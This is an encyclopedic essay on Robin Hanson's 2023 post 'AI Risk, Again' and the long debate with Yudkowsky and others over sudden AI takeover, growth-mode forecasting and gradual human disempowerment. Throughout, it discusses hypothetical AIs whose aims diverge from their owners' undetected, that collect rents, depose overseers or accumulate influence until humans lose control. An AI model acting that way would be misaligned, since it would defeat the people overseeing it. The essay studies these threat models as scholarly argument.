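# Robin Hanson's "AI Risk, Again" and the argument over sudden AI takeover

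## Hanson's 2023 post and the debate it continued

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since 2008 against the idea that a single artificial intelligence could improve itself so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world before anyone can react. The idea's main advocate is Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist behind the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. Both men use the word *foom* for this explosive rise in one AI system's power, from tiny compared with the world economy to greater than all the rest of it. By early 2023 the argument was nearly fifteen years old, and it suddenly had a large audience. OpenAI had released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model (a program that learns to predict the next piece of text), and people who feared foom were calling such releases irresponsible. They wanted regulators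 to slow or stop AI progress until researchers had caught up on alignment, the match between an AI's aims and what its owners or humanity want.

Hanson (2023) answered them in *AI risk, again*, posted on 3 March on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He expects an enormous change in the next few centuries, with a transition of roughly a decade, most likely to an economy that AI dominates, after which the economy might double every few months. But he expects many competing organisations to go through it together. Leaders already take something for themselves at the expense of owners and customers, competition keeps the amount tolerable, and he thinks people could put up with AIs that took two or four times as much. He calls foom logically possible but very far from experience. It requires a small venture to stumble on one extremely potent innovation, keep it from rivals and manage its own sudden size.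 The system must also be an agent with its own goals and plans, rather than a tool that only does the tasks it is given, and its aims must diverge from its owners' without any test catching this in time. Chatbots look to him especially unlike that. He opposes a precautionary slowdown because he fears that regulation would halt progress altogether, as he thinks it largely did with nuclear power, and because people know too little about future AI to learn much yet about controlling it. On 7 March he added a note on next-token predictors, the kind of model behind ChatGPT. Some say that with enough data and hardware these will match or beat humans at many kinds of behaviour. Hanson replies that even then, a system would need great skill at designing and testing alternative architectures before it could attempt foom, and that this skill would not guarantee success.

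### The debates of 2008 and 2011

In 2008 Yudkowsky also wrote for Overcoming Bias, and he and Hanson argued there for much of November and December, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. MIRI later released the posts as a free ebook of about 730 pages, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In an outside summary, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom (2013) wrote that Hanson thought the scenario quite unlikely, that Yudkowsky thought it reasonably likely if civilisation did not collapse first, and that both accepted they might be wrong. Yudkowsky took "fast" to mean weeks or hours, according to a passage quoted in 1a3orn's *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a pseudonymous blogger's audit of the ebook's predictions.

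He had in mind recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the design of AI and each gain helps produce the next. In "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion", from June 2008, he treats evolution and human thought as two kinds of search, both of which hit very small targets (a working cat, a working car) in a huge space of possible designs. He then distinguishes the process that searches from what it finds. Cats, for example, do not redesign the natural selection that produced them. Scientists build on each other's discoveries, but they do it with the same brain that the first farmers had. Occasionally an invention improves the search itself, as sex did in biology and science did among humans, and progress is faster from then on. An AI that understood its own source code could improve any part of itself, including the part that does the improving.

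He illustrated the difference with a wheelbarrow. If a labourer pushes it at constant speed, dx/dt = c and the distance covered grows linearly with time. If the speed is proportional to the distance already covered, dx/dt = kx and the distance grows exponentially. On this view, an AI must pass some threshold of ability before it can "foom", or improve itself explosively; below that, it gets nowhere, like a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain. Yudkowsky answered the objection that each further improvement might take exponentially more work by arguing that evolution had put roughly constant pressure on the human lineage and had not needed exponentially more time for each step.

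Exponential growth alone isn't enough for foom, though. The world economy already grows exponentially, and Hanson commented under his 2023 post that all past economic growth came from recursive self-improvement of the world economy. The wheelbarrow example doesn't settle how large k is or whether the whole loop can stay within one machine.

Hanson pressed that second question hardest in his 2008 posts. In "Fund UberTool?" he asks the reader to imagine being a venture capitalist considering a firm that has found a set of tools unusually good at improving one another. The firm plans to keep the improvements private until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would convince the reader that it had even a tiny chance. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw by 1962 that computers could help people make better computer tools, and whose team demonstrated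 the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had the right idea very early and a skilled team working on it for years, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. In "Friendly Teams", Hanson argues that this happened because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

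Yudkowsky found the comparison flabbergasting. He thought the important factor was how fast a competitor's output turns into a better competitor, and that this explained why human brains took over and Engelbart did not. He has a point, since a laboratory full of ordinary humans is weak evidence about a machine that can redesign itself. But Engelbart's example does count against a looser idea that often accompanies foom, that a head start in tools for making tools is enough by itself to take over.

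Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed more fundamentally about how to forecast. Hanson relied on the *outside view*, forecasting from the record of similar past cases, here the few occasions when the world's growth sped up. Yudkowsky relied on the *inside view*, a causal model of the case at hand. In his example, you can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people, or from the chemistry of the poison, even if you have never seen anyone drink it. He thought only the second kind of reasoning could handle something with no precedent. Hanson disliked the dichotomy. He replied that everybody understands new things through abstractions learned from old ones, and that thousands of researchers had vetted the ones he took from growth economics, whereas Yudkowsky's were new and untested. He was still arguing this in 2023, when he told a commenter that nobody can have a concrete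 inside view of systems nobody has seen.

They also disagreed about whether AIs would share improvements. Yudkowsky concluded from the incompatible designs presented at AI conferences that an AI's improvements to itself would mostly stay with that AI. Even two systems of the same design, he thought, would form thoughts in what amounted to different languages. Hanson expected designs to converge, as they had with most technologies, and improvements to spread once they did. He also thought it marginally more likely that brain emulations, or *ems*, would come before AI coded by hand. An em is a working copy of a particular human brain that runs on a computer.

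In June 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. Yudkowsky guessed that about ten insights, perhaps only one or two of them important, separated existing AI from superhuman AI. Hanson replied that if some people had a better mental architecture but lived in a forest, cut off from everyone else, the rest of us would still outcompete them because they would lack our vast base of accumulated culture. Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson from human history, arguing that humans' mental architecture let them beat other species that had a head start of millions of years.

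Yudkowsky's fullest case is the 2013 report at the end of the ebook, "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics". He argues that more minds help least, bigger or faster minds help more, and better-designed minds help most, so returns on algorithms should dominate an intelligence explosion. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, but he thinks most of the difference between the species is almost certainly algorithmic. A commenter under Liron Shapira's *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023), a reply to Hanson's post, says later books undercut this. Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success* attributes human uniqueness mainly to better transmission of knowledge. Herculano-Houzel's *The Human Advantage* describes large primates as already having the biggest brains they can feed, which suggests there was strong pressure for bigger brains all along. If Henrich is right, human evolution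 is better evidence for Hanson's forest than for a core algorithm that one project might stumble on.

### From 2014 to 2023

Hanson kept restating his case after the debate ended. LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists a further post in 2014. In September 2019, he said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk. He argued that people would know more about the problem later and that effort spent now had other uses. No argument for urgency that he had heard persuaded him, in part because he rejected the theory that AI would arrive very quickly and in a concentrated way.

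Hanson (2022), in *Why not wait on AI risk?*, recalled that he had been part of the conversation about AI risk when it was starting, as a relative skeptic. The conversation had since grown much larger, but it seemed to him that no one in it had engaged him in years. He concluded, as a LessWrong member quotes him in *Robin Hanson asks "Why not wait on AI risk?"*, that the worry is much more about change in general than about AI in particular. Scott Alexander offers one explanation for the neglect in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Machine learning had advanced much faster than brain uploading, which made Hanson's position look less relevant than it had in 2008, and the researcher Paul Christiano had become the leading advocate of gradual change. Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

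The 2023 post partly repairs that weakness. It treats ems as just one form that AI might take, and its forecast doesn't depend on them. Hanson drops Engelbart and the 2022 line about change in general, and instead discusses what foom would require, how badly people control organisations today, and chatbots. He also sees more harm in acting early. In 2019 he thought the effort would be better spent elsewhere, and now he thinks it could lead to regulation that might stop progress for good. But he also leaves out the thousands of small insights, which weakens his case because they explained why one potent innovation should not be enough. Without them he relies mostly on the fact that nothing of the kind has happened before.

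### Who forecast deep learning better?

Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, took off in 2012, a year after the Jane Street debate. Yudkowsky claims that later events fit his views better than Hanson's. He admits that deep learning scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than in the picture he had presented to Hanson. But he says Hanson was more wrong, because Hanson expected nothing like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to exist.

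The old text gives some support to the "generalised" part. Yudkowsky argued that a machine could not match people at, say, biology research without being able to learn many other jobs. He also remembers arguing that people design cars without a special brain region for it, as a hint that simple architectures generalise, but 1a3orn searched the ebook and could not find that argument. Yudkowsky predicted breadth there, but did not clearly say that a simple network would have it.

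"Scaled" holds up less well. In 2008 Yudkowsky estimated that a mind about as smart as a human could run on a desktop computer of the day, maybe even on one from 1996, and he consistently ranked hardware below algorithms. The breakthroughs came from people who used far more hardware, and between 2012 and 2020 the computing power spent on training runs doubled about every six months. After the 2011 debate, Hanson had written that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously", which is probably the best forecast in the book. Yudkowsky's 2013 report allows for a large agency that runs its AI on huge amounts of hardware from the start, but he considers this less likely.

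Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, accuses Hanson of having denied transfer learning (reusing on one task what a network learned on another), denied that deep learning could scale at all, and held that every problem needs its own heavily tailored algorithm. When a commenter raised this under the 2023 post, Hanson replied that Gwern offered no quotes and that he did not recall saying any of these things. He added that he still believed in ems and did not see that belief as disproved.

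Hanson does not deny transfer or scaling in any of the passages that 1a3orn quotes, and the line about hardware suggests the opposite. Gwern is closer to right about tailoring, because of Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to build an AI by writing facts about the world into a database by hand. Hanson admired Cyc in 2008 and expected serious AI projects to import its contents if knowing lots mattered as much as Lenat thought. Yudkowsky called nearly all of it bogus, and he was plainly right. By 2011 Hanson acknowledged that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong kind. His view on ems was a smaller error, because although AI clearly came first, both men had given very wide ranges of dates.

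Both sides have evidence about whether an AI needs humanity's accumulated knowledge. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength at Go in 2017 without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as evidence against Hanson. Hanson thought it was very weak evidence, since he had always accepted that narrow tools could progress quickly without such knowledge. Language models, which are far less narrow, support Hanson's side because they learned from a significant fraction of everything people have written.

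Developments in AI have mostly supported Hanson's view on sharing. Developers converged on neural networks, and largely on one design, the transformer, so an improvement to it helps with speech, images and text. It is less clear whether what one trained system has learned can be transferred to another. Engineers can merge two networks by averaging their weights, but commenters on the audit object that this works only if the networks had a common starting point, and that developers mostly retrain from scratch.

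1a3orn scores Hanson a little ahead overall but allows for readings from a tie to a clear win, which seems about right. The result bears on foom indirectly, because a project that must buy enormous amounts of hardware is slower and easier to notice than one in a basement, and methods that spread quickly also reach the project's rivals.

### Replies to the post

Yudkowsky seems never to have replied to the 2023 post. When a reader asked Hanson to invite him to a second debate, Hanson said the invitation was generally open. Hanson argued his case on podcasts, first on Richard Hanania's in March (*Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*) and then on Bankless (*We're Not Going to Die*, 2023), which had interviewed Yudkowsky earlier. His essay *What are reasonable AI fears?* (2023) followed that spring.

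Many readers on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, were unconvinced. One began, "I don't get it, seriously I do not understand," and argued that developers are racing to build systems that do what nobody knows how to do, so of course the results will lie far from prior experience. Others in the thread saw the old disagreement between the outside view and the inside view. One of them recommended dropping both terms, because anyone who thinks hard about which trends to extrapolate already has a model. Hanson also had some support, mainly from a reader who feared that regulators would stifle the technology over unproven speculation.

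The main published reply came within about a day from Liron Shapira, who places himself in "the Eliezer AI-risk camp" and debated Hanson in 2024. Shapira gives Hanson a passing grade for his description of the foom scenario. But he complains that Hanson talks past people like him in much of the rest of the post by describing how humans might fare in a world that already contains superhuman AI. If anyone is alive to study that world, Shapira says, he has already lost the argument. His first objection is to an earlier step, Hanson's extrapolation from a table of past economic eras. Shapira sees the trend in the table but finds no rule of inference that entitles Hanson to continue it.

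## Forecasting AI's effects from the history of economic growth

The table comes from *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, revised 2000). Hanson took estimates of world output over two million years and looked for a few steady growth rates that would reproduce them. He calls each period of steady growth a growth mode. The economy doubles at a roughly constant pace within a mode, until a much faster mode takes over.

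Hanson fitted two versions. The simpler one adds up several exponential curves, so the largest curve at any date dominates growth. His preferred version combines an old mode x and a new mode y as (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a). With a = 1 this is plain addition. A large a means the economy switches abruptly to the faster mode, and an a near zero means the change is very slow. The best-fitting value of a was 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. In Hanson's explanation, farming replaced hunting because the two competed for land and labour, whereas industry and farming helped each other grow.

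| Growth mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Doubling time, preferred version | Start of dominance, preferred version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| (no clear interpretation) | 58 years | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

The two figures for industry differ because, in the preferred version, the present is in the middle of a long transition and growth has not yet reached the full industrial rate.

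Hanson forecasts the next growth mode by assuming that the next jump in speed will resemble the earlier ones. The preferred version then gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, while the simple sum gives one of about three weeks to four years. In another version of the abstract, Hanson writes that the record "weakly suggests" a much faster mode within a century.

The data are thin, with only 54 points in the series. Nobody measured output for most of history, so Hanson relies on the economic historian Brad De Long, who inferred it from population. Only two population estimates cover the period before 10,000 BC, one of about ten thousand people two million years ago and one of about half a million, which Hanson places at 750,000 BC, so steady growth among hunters is closer to an assumption than a finding.

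Hanson checked the method by refitting it to pre-1900 data. The simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it actually grew 37-fold. The preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth, because it put the arrival of the industrial mode around 2060. He concluded that the method predicts growth rates better than dates.

The years since then are another test of the preferred version, which predicts doublings every couple of weeks in the next mode, and it has already overestimated growth in the current one. For 2020 it gives the farming and industrial growth rates equal weight, which implies a doubling time of about twelve and a half years and falling. World output took about 19 years to double after 2000, according to Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*.

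### What doubling every few months would mean

In the 2023 post Hanson says "every few months or faster", which is a little less extreme. He uses a figure of 15 years for today's doubling time, or growth of about 4.7% a year. An economy that doubled every three months would be 16 times as large after one year, and one that doubled every two months would be 64 times as large. Hanson's scenario would be a larger change than the industrial revolution, in a fraction of the time. It is gradual only compared with foom, in that many organisations would take part and people would see it coming.

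The estimate that the economy could double in a few months is based on factory output as much as on the growth record. Hanson says in *When will computers be smarter than humans?* that a typical factory produces as much value in a few months as it cost to build. The economy can't double that fast today because factories need workers, and the human population takes decades to double. If factories could also make AIs that do nearly all human work, they could produce everything needed for more factories.

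Hanson's blog post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* connects this to the AK model, a textbook growth model in which output is proportional to capital (Y = AK). If owners reinvest a share s of output and no capital wears out, capital grows as dK/dt = sAK and doubles every ln 2/(sA) years. Suppose a factory produces its own value in three months, so that A = 4 per year. Capital then doubles in about nine weeks if owners reinvest everything, or about four months if they reinvest half.

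This is a better argument than the table because it gives a cause. It also explains why Hanson singles out AI from thousands of imaginable feedback loops. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he points out that wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. Even radical nanotechnology would mostly cut the cost of capital for manufacturing, which was less than 10% of US GDP. Only something that replaces human time and attention affects enough of the economy to change its overall growth rate so much.

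But a factory's output includes the value of the parts and energy it buys. Mines, power stations and chip plants would have to double their output on the same schedule, and the slowest of them would limit the rest. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who went on leave in mid-2026 to work for the AI company Anthropic, has modelled how this problem affects growth. Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of a journal article, compares the economy to a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link. Tasks that people still do slowly hold back the tasks that machines do fast. Jones thinks AI will probably transform the economy over decades. If it eventually automates almost all the weak links, annual growth might exceed 5%, compared with the average of about 2% for US output per person over the past 150 years. That would be a boom by normal standards, but an economy growing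 at 5% still takes 14 years to double, and Hanson's forecast requires the weak links to be almost entirely gone.

The source of the decade-long transition is less clear. In 2008 Hanson wrote that if the next transition were as gradual as the industrial revolution, the economy would be doubling annually within three years of the first clear departure from normal growth, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* also gives five years. His general rule is that each transition took less time than the economy had previously taken to double, so the upper limit today is 15 years.

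Past transitions all fell below that limit, but by widely varying amounts. Industry took over in a few centuries, roughly a third of the previous doubling time of about 900 years. A third of today's 15-year doubling time would be five years. Farming took a few millennia, when the previous doubling time was over 200,000 years, and the same proportion today would be two or three months. A LessWrong commenter complained that anyone who predicts a fourth data point from three ought to have massive error bars, and Hanson's own numbers support this. The decade figure matters because he later relies on it to argue that developers would have time to notice misbehaving AI.

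### When is it legitimate to extrapolate?

Shapira makes a broader objection in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*. He imagines that someone accidentally drops a 100-megaton bomb on New York and asks whether this would kill all of humanity. You would work out the effects of the blast and of losing the region's economy. It would be absurd to answer that economic eras have never changed within minutes. Shapira suspects that you know the growth record is irrelevant here only because you have already thought through the physics. If so, your conclusion comes from the causal model, and you cite the trend afterwards when it happens to agree. He accepts that past cases help to correct a known bias, such as people's tendency to underestimate how long their projects will take, but he sees no reason to trust them in general.

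Hanson replied in the comments that Shapira calls his method of estimating rates arbitrary but offers no alternative, and only appeals to uncertainty. Shapira answered that there are probably simple designs for machines that can plan their way to almost any outcome, and asked why the path to the first one should be long. His answer is a reason to take a short path seriously, but it doesn't give a rate either.

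Hanson's rule, stated in the 1998 paper, is to treat the size of each jump in growth, and the amount of growth between jumps, as draws from an unchanging distribution. The rule covers only innovations that speed up the whole economy, so the bomb isn't a counterexample. Hanson and Shapira disagree about whether advanced AI would be such an innovation or something more like the bomb, and no number of past growth modes can settle this. Hanson has a causal argument for fast growth, the one about factories, but he relies much more on precedent for his claim that the growth will be widely shared.

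Forecasts based on past growth also depend on the curve fitted to it. Roodman, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, fits one curve to the long-run record instead of dividing it into separate growth modes. In the simplest form of his model, dy/dt = sy^(1+B), the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger. He estimates B at 0.55, so each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by almost half. Such a curve reaches infinity on a finite date, and the median date in his full model, which adds random shocks, is 2047. Roodman doesn't believe in infinite output, but he takes the result as a hint that output could grow enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or that the system could collapse.

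In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and predicted that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, and the prediction is a famous warning against reading such curves literally. Hanson tried a similar curve in his own paper, and it missed the data by 10% on average, compared with 1.8% for the sum of four exponentials. But his sum has more adjustable parameters, and Roodman's version of the curve with shocks also fits well. Both men expect much faster growth than conventional forecasts do. Because they reach that conclusion through incompatible models, Hanson's with sudden jumps and Roodman's with continuous acceleration, it deserves more trust than the timetable.

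Hanson's main argument from history is that no tiny part of the world suddenly exterminated all the rest during the human, farming or industrial revolutions. He admits that a single underlying innovation probably lay behind each revolution, but says that large parts of the relevant world then grew together. Another LessWrong commenter thought this obviously wrong, arguing that humans began as perhaps a few thousand individuals in East Africa and that the other hominids are gone apart from some shared genes. The commenter added that farming began with 100,000 to a million people in Mesopotamia and almost no hunter-gatherers are left, and that industry began with a few million people in Britain.

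The commenter is right about how these transitions began. Hanson wrote in a 2008 article that "a few" of four million humans settled down to farm, and that their descendants soon made up most of the world's population. A weaker version of Hanson's claim survives, because these changes were slow enough for others to copy. Industry, for example, spread to many countries within a few generations. One reader of Hanson's blog made this point in his defense, but added that it would fail if an AI could improve itself in minutes or hours, since competitors couldn't learn that fast. The precedents are therefore reassuring about a lone project only if the next transition is slow, and even slow transitions went badly for some people who stayed outside the new economy.

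### Automation scares and AI's share of pay

Hanson thinks people regularly mistake impressive demonstrations for the start of a transition. He counts a burst of anxiety about automation roughly every three decades since at least the 1930s, and in his 2019 interview with AI Impacts he listed booms in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, the 1990s and the present. He was once caught up in the excitement himself. In 1983, as a 25-year-old physics student, he read about some new AI demos, decided that machines must be close to out-thinking humans, and left for Silicon Valley, where he spent nine years on AI research. (This doesn't fit the thirty-year spacing very well, but nothing much depends on the spacing.)

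Shapira doesn't regard the earlier scares as evidence. He believes in a critical threshold somewhere around human-level ability, like the point at which a pile of uranium sustains a chain reaction, and he thinks the impact of machines below it is irrelevant. That goes too far, since the scares do show that even experts watching demos misjudge how close machines are to human-level ability. But they can't show that the present alarm is false. Hanson expects a real transition eventually, so he needs some sign that would distinguish it from a scare.

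Hanson says it will be time to worry about displacement when AI's share of income gets high, and that so far it has been very low and has risen very slowly. In today's economy, human workers earn far more than machines, machines far more than computers, and computers far more than AI. He also told AI Impacts that he would like someone to track the automation of US jobs as a proxy for AI progress.

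It's a sensible measure because it is hard to fake with a demo, but it's less certain how much warning it gives. In 2008 Hanson compared tasks to a landscape and machine ability to a rising sea, with people doing only the tasks still above water because machines do the rest more cheaply. If the sea reaches a wide plateau, a small further rise lets machines take over a huge number of jobs at once. Hanson expected such a plateau mainly if ems came first, since an em would match human ability at most tasks. With other kinds of AI, the ground may be more uneven and the flood slower. But even steady growth from a low base can surprise people. If AI's share of pay were 1% and doubled every year, it would pass half in six years.

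### Growth and jobs in 2026

By this measure, AI had displaced few people by late 2026. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), an analysis that US Federal Reserve economists mostly completed in June, found small and mixed effects on the labour market. Most firms used AI lightly or not at all. US productivity growth had picked up, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI.

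The clearest signs of AI's effect on jobs concern young workers. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* cites a Stanford study that found a 13% decline in the early-career jobs most exposed to AI. Other results are mixed. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes work by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, who found that unemployment rose less in occupations more exposed to AI. Iscenko and Millet found that job postings fell more in these occupations, but that the fall began in 2022, which is early for AI to have caused it.

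Effects on total output are also small. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main public model to simulate the US economy with and without the boom in data centres. Spending on data centres and their equipment had reached about 2.5% of GDP, or some $840 billion a year, but by the third quarter of 2026 the boom had raised GDP by about 0.3%, because most of the equipment was imported. Including the rise in share prices brings this to about 0.6%, and lowers unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. These effects come from people spending money on AI or spending their gains from it. Furman left out what AI itself produces, and describes the signs of higher productivity as "debatable and not large". The effects of Hanson's factories, by contrast, would come from machines producing more machines.

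Neither set of figures measures what AI is able to do. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), Furman estimates that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the White House Council of Economic Advisers did with 35 when he ran it. Carollo and colleagues say AI already appears to be speeding up research, and cite the apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. In 2019 Hanson found it odd that AI researchers in surveys expected computers to be able to do almost everything long before most jobs were lost, since if computers can do everything more cheaply, "then they will, right?" The experience of 2026 suggests that the researchers had a point, and that the share of work AI could do may be much larger than its share of pay.

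Hanson's paper suggests looking for a new growth mode in a small sector, which may already be growing at something like the future rate well before it affects total output. His tentative example is science, where the number of journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took about a century to double. AI companies look a bit like this today. Carollo and colleagues report that these companies have grown extremely fast and already account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output. But Hanson warns that fast-growing sectors almost always slow down once the size of the wider economy limits them, so AI's growth so far would look much the same if this were an ordinary boom.

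As AI improved, Hanson's dates moved later. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, said that the economy might enter a new growth mode within about 50 years. Ten years later, one of his estimates was 2075. By 2019 he thought that AI was at least a century away and perhaps several. When GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, he gave a median date of roughly 2150 for human-level AI. He was "pretty sure" that it wouldn't arrive within thirty years, and offered to bet on it. Around the time of the 2023 post, traders on a prediction market gave a 15% chance that by that July he would publicly move his median to before 2075.

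Hanson based his date of 2150 on AI's small share of pay and on AI researchers' estimates of how far their fields had come, not on the growth record. The simple sum of exponentials gave possible dates of 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162 for the next transition, and most of the preferred version's dates also fall before 2100. In 2019 he said he would be very surprised to find anyone with broad experience of AI who thought the field was almost there. Jones now lists several observers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who expect machines to match people at every task within the next few decades. Hanson's confidence about the next thirty years looks badly misplaced after what AI has learned to do since, but his expectation that these advances would take time to show up in the economy has held up much better.

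## Competition as a check on AI, and the case for waiting

If AI comes to dominate the economy through many firms instead of one, as Hanson expects, people would still have to control AIs that did most of the work, including management. Hanson thinks they could, because they already live among powerful agents whom they control badly. Politicians, generals and company leaders take something for themselves, and occasionally there are coups. In his 2023 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson calls what leaders take "control rents" and treats their size as a rough measure of how hard control is. He thinks these rents are higher at nonprofits and publicly traded companies than at privately held ones, and that people who are culturally distant from their leaders, such as the poor, usually lose more to them. AI managers would be more distant still, so he allows for rents to double or quadruple.

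Hanson argued in 2022 that most of the ways people hurt each other occur within relationships such as employer and employee or landlord and tenant, and that competition limits the harm in each. Tenants can leave a bad landlord, and armies deter other armies. If AIs took over these roles, they would have AI competitors, and humans would have AI advisers. A taxi firm whose scheduling AI stopped sending cars to passengers would notice quickly and replace it. An AI that ran the whole firm, or an army, could do substantial damage before its owners cut off its supplies, but Hanson sees no reason why this should worry outsiders much more than a coup by human managers would. That is plausible for a taxi firm but much less so for an army, since a coup in a nuclear-armed state concerns everyone.

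### How much could people afford to lose?

Hanson gives no figure for today's rents, but if they were 5% of the return on capital, to pick a number for illustration, four times that would be 20%. If humans own everything at first, AI managers keep 20% of the returns on human property, and everyone reinvests all they get, then after n doublings the economy is 2ⁿ times its original size and human wealth is 2^(0.8n) times its original size. Five doublings make the economy 32 times as large and humans 16 times as rich, which fits Hanson's promise of a "rich and growing future", but AIs then own half of everything. After twenty doublings, humans are about 65,000 times as rich as they were at the start and own about 6% of the total. If the economy doubled every three months, this would take five years. Today's rents don't reduce humanity's share of wealth because humans collect them.

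Coups would add to these losses. If ten of 1,000 equal-sized ventures escape their owners' control in a year, humans lose another 1%. But if 600 of them run on the same AI system and it fails everywhere in the same way, humans could lose 60% at once. So whether rents double or quadruple matters less than whether failures stay separate and whether people who own a shrinking share of the world can still enforce their claim to it.

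### Are organisations a good guide to smarter agents?

Hanson says that large organisations are already "super-intelligences" compared with individual humans. Shapira partly agrees in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, but he expects AIs to be so much more intelligent that we can learn very little about them from experience with human groups. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between minds that are faster than ours, groups that achieve more by working together, and minds that are better in quality. Corporations come closest to the second. They consist of people, so shareholders can hire auditors who are as clever as the managers. Hanson's AI advisers are meant to fill the auditors' role, but this works only if the advisers are honest.

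Hanson makes a more careful argument in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), a reply to Paul Christiano. Christiano had described a catastrophe without foom, in which AIs pursue things that are easy to measure, such as profit or a low number of complaints, and systems that seek influence gradually accumulate it until humans lose control. Hanson read this as a claim about the principal-agent problem. An agent is someone you pay to assist you, and agents can earn extra, called rents, when you and their rivals can't see everything they know and do. Economists have found that this problem gets worse when, for example, results are noisy or agents can easily coordinate, but they haven't found that it gets worse when agents are smarter. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the rents are still modest. Hanson asks the reader to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch choosing ministers,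 and doubts that the child would be worse off with more capable ones.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* that advisers sometimes depose child rulers. A commenter replied that the relevant figure is how often advisers depose child rulers compared with adult ones. Neither side had that figure.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined whether the economics literature supports Hanson. In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, they report that after searching extensively and asking specialists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that contracts are enforceable and that the principal knows every action open to the agent, so they don't cover an AI that thinks of a harmful action nobody foresaw. Christiano told them that his scenario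 doesn't need unusually high rents, since AIs could collect ordinary ones and use them later to gain control, much as in the doubling example. Hanson is right that economists haven't shown smart agents to be more dangerous, but this is weak reassurance because hardly any of them have studied the case.

### Losing influence without a takeover

In a January 2024 essay from his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote that Hanson too readily assumes law and social incentives will keep protecting people from murder or violent dispossession once AIs have most of the hard power. A commenter defended Hanson by arguing that AIs needn't form a natural coalition. The commenter compared them to smart people, who could in principle band together and defeat everyone else but don't, because they have different interests and don't see themselves as one group.

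This is a good objection to stories that simply assume AIs would act together. It is less reassuring for people who have no power of their own, since divided rulers can still mistreat them. The bitter rivalry between European empires didn't save the societies they colonised. The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho thinks the closest precedent for what AI could do is the cultural devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism, though he also considers competition policy a critical tool for preventing such an outcome.

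Others think competition itself would cause harm. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve human needs largely because they depend on human participation. Wages make up about 60% of US output, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, firms that insist on close human oversight lose to firms that let AIs decide, even if no AI plots against anyone. Governments, too, have needed people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers. States funded by oil already tend to be less responsive to their citizens, and a state funded by taxes from AI companies, with automated police, would need its citizens even less.

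Kulveit and colleagues don't expect one of these systems to rescue the others. For example, if a government taxed AI firms and paid everyone an income, people could buy food, but the state would gain economic leverage over them and lose a reason to listen to them. In the milder outcome, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people stay rich but have less and less say in events. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run activities bid up the price of land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities.

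Hanson's fellow George Mason economist Tyler Cowen called this one of the smarter arguments he had seen, but was far from convinced. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), he asks when humans were ever in control. Nobody steers the world economy, but Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens when it stops needing people. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to the paper, makes a sharper objection. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the dominant states. If their AIs do what they want, why would they compete so fiercely that they lost power themselves? This is a good reason to doubt that all humans would lose influence, but most still could, and the reply accepts that power could end up with a small number of owners, executives and officials.

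Shapira, who had complained that Hanson skipped ahead to a world with superhuman AI, has since moved towards this worry. In *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity?*, Shapira (2026) argues that even if people could align superintelligence, the resulting equilibrium would be lethal.

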